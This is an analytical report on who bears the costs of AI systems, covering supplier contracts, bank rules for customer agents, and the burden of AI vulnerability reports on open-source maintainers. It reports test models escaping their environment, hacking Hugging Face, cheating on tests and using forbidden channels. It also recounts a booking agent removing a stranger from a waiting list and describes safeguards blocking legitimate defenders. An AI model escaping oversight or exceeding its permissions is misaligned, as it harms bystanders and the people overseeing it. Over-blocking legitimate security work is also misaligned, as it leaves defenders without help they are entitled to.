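Suppliers of standard AI products commonly disclaim responsibility for the output and leave its use to the customer, according to Morgan Lewis. According to an online wiki, stateofai.pages.dev, the contract analysts TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found that only 17% of AI contracts included a warranty, or contractual promise, that the product would match its documentation. The figure is second-hand and dates from March 2025, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, even a deployer that studies a system card carefully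 will often have no contractual claim when the model does not behave as described.

Warranties also get weaker when several companies contribute to a product. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a customer can use features that other companies supply through Anthropic's service, but Anthropic takes no responsibility for them. If the shop connected its assistant to another firm's delivery tracker this way and the tracker caused the fault, the shop would have to take the matter up with that firm.

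#### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually when somebody else sues. The best-known ones in AI contracts cover intellectual property claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company covers customers that use its models through their own software if a third party claims that the output infringes that party's intellectual property. The shop might be able to use this promise if the assistant wrote a product description that copied a rival's catalogue. According to the same stateofai.pages.dev table, TermScout and CodeX found that 33% of AI suppliers offered such an indemnity.

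The exceptions are broad. OpenAI will not pay if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing. ConductAtlas counts six exceptions, including trademark claims and cases where the customer combined the output with products that are not OpenAI's. It warns that this last exception could cover common arrangements, such as using models from several suppliers or letting a model look things up in the customer's own documents. The shop's assistant looks things up in the shop's order records, so the exception might apply to it. OpenAI also excludes a feature that generates speech, so customers must deal with claims about copied voices themselves.

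None of this helps with a leaked address, which has nothing to do with intellectual property. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's terms also require the customer to cover third-party claims that arise from the customer's inputs or from breaches of Anthropic's policies. The address came from order records that the shop had connected to the model, so if the sister sued Anthropic, Anthropic might argue that these records were the shop's input and ask the shop to pay its legal costs.

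#### Liability caps

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, Anthropic's cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither side can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. The stateofai.pages.dev table gives a lower cap for Anthropic, the greater of six months' fees or $100, which may come from an older version of the terms. The same table lists OpenAI's cap as twelve months' fees, with no cap on the intellectual property indemnity.

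Suppose the shop has paid Anthropic 2,000 dollars a month for a year. A fault in the model then costs it 90,000 dollars, of which 30,000 is refunds the assistant should not have issued and 60,000 is profit lost when customers left.

| Step | Amount (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 90,000 |
| Less lost profits, which the terms exclude | −60,000 |
| Loss that can still count | 30,000 |
| Cap at twelve months' fees | 24,000 |
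| Most that the shop can recover | 24,000 |
| Loss that the shop bears | 66,000 |

The shop can recover at most 27% of its loss, and only if it can show that Anthropic broke the contract and a court treats the refunds as a direct loss. If the cap were six months' fees, it could recover at most 12,000 dollars. Under the twelve-month cap, it could recover at most 2,000 dollars if the fault had occurred in its first month as a customer.

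Caps like this are not unique to AI. ConductAtlas finds them on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, and there are good reasons for them. Clyde & Co points out that one defect in a widely used model can affect thousands of users at once. If 10,000 shops each lost 90,000 dollars to the same fault, their losses would total 900 million dollars, compared with the 240 million they pay in yearly fees. A developer that had to cover all those losses would charge much more or refuse to serve small businesses. Many shops might prefer a cheap service with a low cap to an expensive one with something like insurance.

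That choice makes sense only if the shop can judge the risk it is accepting, and often it cannot. A cap also gives the developer less reason to look for faults. Morgan Lewis describes a compromise in which a general cap covers ordinary defects, while separate or higher limits apply to problems such as breaches of confidentiality and data protection failures. This would suit the shop, whose main worry is leaked addresses. But customers who win such terms, along with accuracy standards and agreed tests, tend to be sophisticated. The shop gets the standard contract, although it is less able than a large bank to test the model or absorb a loss.

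#### The customer's duties

Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, a customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account. On 30 September 2026, the company added duties for people who use its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas, these users must give the agents clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor what they do, and are liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf.

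These duties are sensible as advice, since the user decides what the agent may spend and on what. They are harsher as a rule about who pays, because an agent can misread a clear instruction, and the user then has to pay for the mistake without being able to see why it happened. Constant monitoring would also remove much of the benefit of handing over the task, as it would if somebody at the shop had to watch every refund the assistant issued.

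### Passing the cost on to the customer

Businesses further along the chain use the same kinds of clauses. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), updated in March, customers bear the risk of letting an AI agent into their accounts. The terms cover agents that customers bring from elsewhere, which protects the bank from software it did not choose.

JPMorgan treats whatever a customer's agent does as the customer's own act, and accepts no obligation to check whether the customer approved it. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. A customer who withdraws permission must keep a record and produce it if the bank asks. The bank can cut off an agent at any time without notice. Its definition of "agent" includes software that acts with no autonomy.

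A customer who lets an OpenAI agent pay bills from a JPMorgan account therefore bears the loss under both companies' contracts if the agent pays the wrong person. OpenAI's terms make the user liable for the transaction, and JPMorgan's treat the payment as the customer's own instruction. Neither company has to show that the customer was careless. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, would not change this because they do not cover lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

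JPMorgan's reasoning is easy to follow, since the bank doesn't control the agent, can't see how it works and has no contract with its maker. But customers may reasonably feel that they know no more about the agent than the bank does, and the bank may be better placed to notice an odd payment before the money leaves. It already reviews transfers for fraud, but it tells customers that it will not automatically check whether an agent's transactions are sensible. The terms still leave in place any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

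By October the bank had gone further. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors it would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts, because this was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said that the bank blocks agents it catches logging in with customers' credentials, but still supports data sharing that customers authorise through specialist intermediaries. The March terms still matter for any agent the bank fails to catch.

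Meta had taken a very different view a month earlier, when it launched a personal agent called Muse and made finance central to the launch. Muse users can connect their accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, and get advice based on their balances, transactions and investments. Muse mainly needs to read the accounts, while JPMorgan worries about agents that log in and act. The companies also have different stakes, since Meta gains users if people find the agent helpful, while the bank has to deal with customers who lose money.

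The evidence for the bank's caution is mixed. Hong links that caution to earlier incidents in which agents gained unauthorised access to government health-data services. He also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. That campaign shows what criminals can do with agents, but it is much weaker evidence that an assistant a customer has chosen will misuse the customer's account.

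The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Customers can use these assistants to analyse investments, set up savings plans and place trades. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. A mistaken trade can still be expensive, but the assistants cannot send a customer's money to a fraudster. These limits reduce the possible loss, whereas JPMorgan's terms only settle who bears it. But the bank has to build and maintain a restricted connection, and customers get a less capable assistant.

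Other American banks have relied on their terms to hold customers responsible for their AI agents. In November, Citi warned customers against using outside agents on its online and mobile services and told them they were responsible for what such agents did for them (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Wells Fargo told its customers they were responsible for how their agents handled their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). A customer who dislikes one bank's terms may therefore find a similar rule at another.

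Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are working on a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. This would remove one of JPMorgan's difficulties, because the bank could tell an authorised agent from a thief with a stolen password. It would not help a customer whose authorised agent misunderstood an instruction and paid the wrong bill.

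## What happens to people and organisations that never agreed to use the model?

A bank customer whose agent pays the wrong bill has at least accepted the bank's terms, however one-sided, but bystanders have no contract to rely on and may never have heard of the model that harms them. In July 2026 the main bystander was a large technology company with its own security staff, and even its losses are hard to add up.

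### A break-in during testing

Hugging Face's platform for AI models and data has 18 million individual users and 200,000 business customers, according to Fortune (2026). In July, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

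| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After a second alert, OpenAI makes repairs and then resumes its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it |
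| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts the models down in stages |

The advice of 27 June is the hardest to defend in hindsight, because staff had already traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. OpenAI did more after the second alert, taking the affected service offline, cutting off the agents' access and blocking the weaknesses it had found. The tests then ran for three days before the intrusion began.

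OpenAI connected its models to the break-in a week after the break-in ended. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The shutdown then took more than a week. OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with this family of models by 23 July, but found one more copy running on 29 July.

### Who did the work

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with software that uses a language model to sort real warnings from daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then worked around the clock to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. They used an open-weight model because the safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work. They closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face also brought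 in outside forensic specialists, reported the matter to the police and said it would contact any partners or customers whose data the intruder had reached.

There was a lot to repair. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Some of the work fell to Hugging Face's users. The company advised them to replace their access tokens (the passwords that software uses to log in) and check their accounts for unusual activity. If one user in a hundred spent ten minutes on this, together they spent 30,000 unbilled hours, worth 900,000 dollars at 30 dollars an hour.

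OpenAI began helping Hugging Face after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI passed on credentials it had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. It then assisted with the investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's published analysis. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work, according to a statement OpenAI (2026) issued on 21 July and later updated. OpenAI's spending on its own repairs mostly protected its own systems and future tests.

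Neither company has published a figure for what the incident cost Hugging Face or announced any compensation. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, and asked it to release the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The computing power was for the wider Hugging Face community, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains, so the sum is a poor measure of the company's own losses. In late July TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

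Delangue chose to ask rather than sue. He may have cared more about the industry's defences than about damages, and OpenAI was a customer of his company. The break-in did not ruin Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September for 12.9 billion dollars, though nobody can tell what the price would have been otherwise. A smaller host might have had no specialists to call and no computers powerful enough to run its own analysis.

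OpenAI has faced other consequences. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect the opening price. A lower price would give OpenAI a reason to be more careful next time, but none of the lost money would reach Hugging Face or its users. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over the incident, which OpenAI says has no merit.

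### The other organisations

OpenAI's models also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. In two of the accounts, they only read data. One account was apparently on Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models took over an application that a Modal customer had left unprotected, while Modal's own platform stayed secure. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services and had seen no sign of wider harm to them.

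OpenAI's test environment included a product made by JFrog, a software company. The models found previously unknown weaknesses in the product, which JFrog then had to fix. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and helped check the repairs, so JFrog and its other customers may be better off, since criminals could have found the same weaknesses first.

The models exposed part of some owners' private test data on Hugging Face's platform by copying it into a public data set.

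Tests by developers other than OpenAI also affected outsiders. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Meta blamed a configuration mistake that had given its model internet access.

### Harm before any release

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage to Hugging Face. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month, but the copies that took part were running in a test with reduced safeguards. A check made only at release would have missed this harm. So would a comparison between releasing a model now and releasing it in three months, because the damage from an earlier test is the same either way.

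OpenAI's own rules left a similar gap, because they required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating. EU reporting rules may not cover an unreleased model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Testing also protects the public. A developer that never measures how well its model can hack may find out only after release, when millions of people can use it. OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. If each test exposed developers to large bills for accidents, some might run fewer tests.

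OpenAI could have watched the models closely without making them less capable. It already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

An invented calculation shows how resuming the tests on 7 July could look reasonable from inside OpenAI. If two more weeks of checks would have cost the company $5 million, and resuming carried a one in ten chance of a break-in that would cost OpenAI $20 million and everyone else $80 million, OpenAI's own expected loss from resuming was $2 million, less than the cost of waiting. Including everyone else's losses, the expected loss was $10 million, so waiting would have been better.

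There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way. The company says the leaders who dealt with the second alert did not understand what the agents had been doing, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen some of it in May. By that account, the information did not reach the right people. But a company that expected to pay the other 80 million would have had more reason to make sure it did.

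### "Rogue" models or management decisions

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that showed AI agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its explanation focuses on the models, which cheated on tests, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also accepts blame, saying that the incident should never have happened and that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

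Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to words such as "rogue" because they make a company's failure sound like a machine's independent choice. They argue that OpenAI's decision-makers set the goals and limits, and that the failures were conventional ones for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days between the first warning and the shutdown of the last copy. They also warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence.

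An expert quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* said the model "was told to do it, and it did it". This goes too far. OpenAI had told its models to solve a set of hacking exercises, and its account contains no instruction to attack Hugging Face. The records it published show one agent reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and others declining to take part. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins dismissed OpenAI's first statement, of 21 July, as public relations first and an admission second. That may be fair, but the August report contained much that embarrassed the company.

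Both descriptions can be true, because nobody directed the attack, but people at OpenAI decided to continue after warnings. Those decisions matter more in working out who should pay. OpenAI could stop the test, isolate it or watch it more closely, while Hugging Face did not know the test existed. Hugging Face could have fixed its own weaknesses earlier, and any company that runs an online service has to expect attacks, but it had less reason to expect one from a customer's research laboratory.

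Outsiders have little independent evidence about those decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes the warnings of May and June. Nguyen and colleagues add that the two groups did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation had worked. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, which might provide some of the missing evidence.

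### A stranger on a waiting list

Hugging Face had logs, engineers and a chief executive whose complaints made the news. Most bystanders have none of these, and many lose too little to attract attention.

In August an Australian man identified only as Andrew described one such case to ABC News. He had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes, and it found a way to reserve them months ahead, beyond the gym's limit. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. When he told it to put the person back, it replied that it could not.

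Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story, but Australia's cyber security agency took it seriously enough to issue advice. ASD (2026) noted that the agent had done what the user asked in a way he had not explicitly approved. Some news reports say the stranger lost a place in the class, but the agency describes a place on the waiting list, which is a smaller loss.

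Several parties could have prevented it. Andrew could have asked the agent to check with him before changing anything. The makers of the booking software could have included a basic check on who was allowed to cancel a booking, which would have protected every customer of every gym that used the software. The model's developer could have trained it to refuse. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software, called the case "pretty fun" and said the latest models from leading developers usually reject such behaviour.

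Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility for an agent's actions can fall on the developer, the cloud host, the deployer and the user. Each of them can then easily blame another. The agency spreads the work further by advising individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and organisations that run online services to look for weaknesses that agents might exploit. A gym that has never bought an AI product may now have to pay for a security review because its members use agents.

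### Why small losses have no claimant

The stranger on the waiting list would have to notice that the place had gone, learn that an agent had taken it, find out whose agent it was and show that the place would have led to a class. If the class was worth 20 dollars and this took two hours of time worth 30 dollars an hour, a sensible person would let it go. Andrew, who knew what had happened, had his agent write to the software company about the weakness, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

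Such losses matter when they happen often. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) suggests that billions of agents could soon be acting for people. If a billion agents each cost a stranger 20 dollars once every ten years, the losses would total 2 billion dollars a year, but each would be too small for anyone to report. The agents might save their owners far more, since an hour saved per owner each year, at 30 dollars an hour, would be worth 30 billion dollars. But the owners would keep those savings, and the strangers would not be compensated.

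Deliberate misuse also causes scattered losses, which are often substantial for the victim. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, and conclude that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The best-known cases are not typical. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred 25 million dollars after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Scams that use a cloned voice to deceive a family, for example by pretending that a grandchild is in trouble, make up a larger share of reported incidents, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026).

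The same study gives figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. The charity assessed 13 AI-generated videos of this kind in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but a rise this large probably has other causes too. Money is a poor measure of this harm, because victims may not know that the images exist or may not want to describe them in court.

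Fraud is easier to count, though most of it goes unreported. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of 632 million dollars, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The study cites surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would represent roughly 92,000 victims.

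It would be wrong to scale up the losses in the same way, because the complaints average about 144,000 dollars each, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than people who lose 200 dollars. The surveys are also old and cover many kinds of fraud. A complaint might mention AI only because the fraudster promised to invest in it. Some victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call even if no AI model had existed.

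Even a victim who complains can rarely tell which model produced the voice or video. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no record of it. The fraudster is to blame but may be abroad or impossible to identify. The bank that sent the money is easier to find and may have been able to stop the payment, but it did not make the fake voice and may never have known about it.

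## What does a release cost the people who defend computer systems?

A bank runs on software written by thousands of people it never hired. When an AI model finds a vulnerability in that software, someone has to confirm it, write and test a fix, and install the fix wherever the software runs. The model's developer pays for little of this work. Defenders did these jobs long before AI, but in 2026 models began to find vulnerabilities much faster than people could fix them.

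### One vulnerability in curl

curl is a free program that moves data between computers, and a great many apps, servers and devices contain a copy. It is open-source software, so anyone may read and reuse its code. A small team of maintainers, the people who look after the code, decides what goes into it.

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a vulnerability to the curl team after finding it with the company's new scanner. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes what followed in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. When someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could break off the upload in a way that left curl using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own code on the victim's computer.

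The team confirmed the fault within hours, using a demonstration that came with the report. It then had to judge how serious the fault was. An attacker would need an upload of roughly the right size and a good idea of how the victim's memory was arranged, and most attempts would probably just crash the program. The team rated the fault "high", the second-highest of its four levels and a rating it had used only twice since 2021.

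To get the fix out sooner, the maintainers shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg did not want to go faster because rushing might create new problems. The new version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Until then the team kept the details secret, though it planned to alert paying customers and the groups that package software for Linux systems in advance.

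Every organisation with a copy of curl then had to find it and update it. Suppose the maintainers spent 100 hours on this vulnerability and 100,000 organisations spent one hour each on the update. The organisations' 100,000 hours would be a thousand times the maintainers' total and would cost 6 million dollars at 60 dollars an hour.

Announcing a repair also creates work. Stenberg says that researchers now feed each newly announced vulnerability to AI models, which look for similar mistakes or for gaps in the repair. Some of these searches make curl safer, but they all produce more reports for the same few people to handle.

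Anthropic did not cause the mistake in curl's code, and a criminal might have found it first. Someone would have had to repair it eventually, unless nobody ever noticed it. AI models make such repairs necessary sooner, and many of them at once.

### More findings than repairs

Many of these costs come from work around Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic started in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes running totals. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the May update of *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

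| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three repairs a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or mistakes and maintainers will decide others are not worth repairing. Many reports were only weeks old.

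Before most findings can reach a maintainer, one of six security firms that Anthropic has engaged must reproduce the fault, judge its severity and write a report. By November these firms had reviewed 17% of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. It sent a further 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

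In its May update, Anthropic reported that serious vulnerabilities took an average of two weeks to repair. By then, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs the company had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the results a staggering failure. VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs, but Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this number covers only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher figure of 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic.

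VulnCheck's other criticisms are harder to answer. It found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. It also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. Most of them may have been of little use to criminals, or repairs may have arrived in time. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat almost every finding as urgent.

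### The load on volunteers

Companies that own their code and employ people to repair it have kept up better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a model to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to these customers repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

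In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while, because they could rest and work on neglected features. They promised paying customers continued support, but no new company signed up. Stenberg concluded that curl's commercial users were not worried. Many may also have grown used to getting the work free.

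The reports resumed in August, and by October Stenberg described the team as "brought to the brink of what we can muster". From 26 October, the team asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly. More people can now help to assess them, and users can learn of fixes sooner. Attackers can also read the reports, so they have slightly longer to exploit a weakness before a fix is released. Stenberg acknowledges that the change disadvantages curl's users, who now bear part of a burden that had become too much for the maintainers.

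Late that month the team joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends projects its findings without human review. On 5 November it emailed them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and the team had not yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs that came with the same email.

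Stenberg says that invented reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026, and that the problem now is the large number of good ones. He complains that AI-written reports are far too long and too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. He also thinks someone else would probably have found the same 45 faults and reported them separately.

The email of 5 November contained nothing serious, but the same scanner had found September's dangerous fault. Maintainers have to read each report to learn whether it is serious. The instructions for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommend it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. curl joined by choice, and Stenberg has said the team may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

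### Repairs that cause outages

Organisations that install a repair take on a new risk, because changing one part of a system can break another. A run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this. The outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

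The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI was not the cause. It partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. However, Associated Press reports an indirect connection to AI, because organisations are rushing to repair vulnerabilities that AI tools have found, and the hurry can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, but that doesn't explain the other outages.

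Hurried patching can be a sensible choice even when it causes outages. Suppose a company can install an update today, with a 1 in 200 chance of an outage that costs 100,000 dollars, or test it for a week first. Installing it today has an expected cost of 500 dollars. If the chance of a break-in during the week is 1 in 1,000 and a break-in would cost 200,000 dollars, waiting has an expected cost of 200 dollars, so the company should test. If AI makes a break-in five times as likely, the expected cost of waiting rises to 1,000 dollars, and the company should install the update untested. Companies in this position would then have more outages, even if attackers never got in.

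### Early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders more time by holding Mythos Preview back from general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's page announcing the programme on 7 April, lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 400 of them, along with 1,600 lesser bugs.

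Some of these discoveries probably prevented serious harm. Mythos Preview found a weakness that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The weakness was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and its maintainers have since repaired it. Repairs like this one benefit people who have never heard of the programme.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a reasonable way to ration access, because repairing one widely used product protects all its customers. But a small firm that makes software for a few dozen clinics would not qualify, although its customers have as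 much to lose as anyone else's. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at best about one in a thousand of them.

curl's maintainers received a scan report in May, as daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, Cornelißen notes, one of low severity remained.

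#### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in credits for using the model and gave 4 million to open-source organisations. The credits mainly paid for finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic itself said was no longer what held up progress. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, which makes the imbalance between credits and donations less severe. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it sets the price, but it also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone.

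If each of the 5,087 reports took maintainers ten hours to check, repair and test, at 60 dollars an hour, the work would cost about 3.1 million dollars. The four million dollars in donations would cover that if the money reached the people who did the work. At 40 hours a report, the work would cost 12.2 million dollars. These sums exclude installing the repairs, which could easily cost more than everything else combined.

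Early access therefore moved much of the cost of finding vulnerabilities and some of the cost of checking them to Anthropic, which engages the six security firms. Large partners paid to repair their own products, which seems fair, because they wrote the faulty code and profit from it. Volunteers still did much of the repair work on open-source software, and everyone who used it had to install the updates.

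The new scanner moves some of the checking back to open-source projects. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 because it was short of people to check them. Sending unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them gets repairs started sooner but gives the projects more work.

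Outsiders could not easily judge the programme's early results. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had repaired almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company has good reason to withhold details of unrepaired vulnerabilities, which attackers could use. It partly meets the objection by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so that anyone can later check that the details match.

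Partners also had only a limited head start. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Organisations that installed their repairs in that time were better protected than before, but a published repair could endanger those that hadn't installed it, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixes.

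### Defenders whom safeguards turn away

Safeguards are meant to protect defenders by keeping dangerous help from attackers, but defenders often need the same help. When Hugging Face staff investigated the July break-in, they had to send commercial models the attackers' commands and code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

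The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left its systems. Hugging Face now advises others to have a suitable model tested and ready before an attack. A company with a large computing budget can follow that advice more easily than a hospital with two technicians. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

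Some of this blocking is deliberate. On 30 June, Anthropic brought back two withdrawn models with stronger filters. In its announcement, quoted by The Stack, it said it had set the filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and that a request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

How much harm such filters prevent is unknown, but a rough calculation shows how much they would have to prevent to be worth having. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million security requests come from attackers, and that the filter blocks 90% of those and 10% of the legitimate ones. It stops 900 harmful requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, or 111 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes 20 minutes, worth 20 dollars, defenders lose about 2 million dollars. The filter is worth having if the harmful requests it stops would have caused more than about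 2,200 dollars of damage each, on average, which seems likely for serious attacks.

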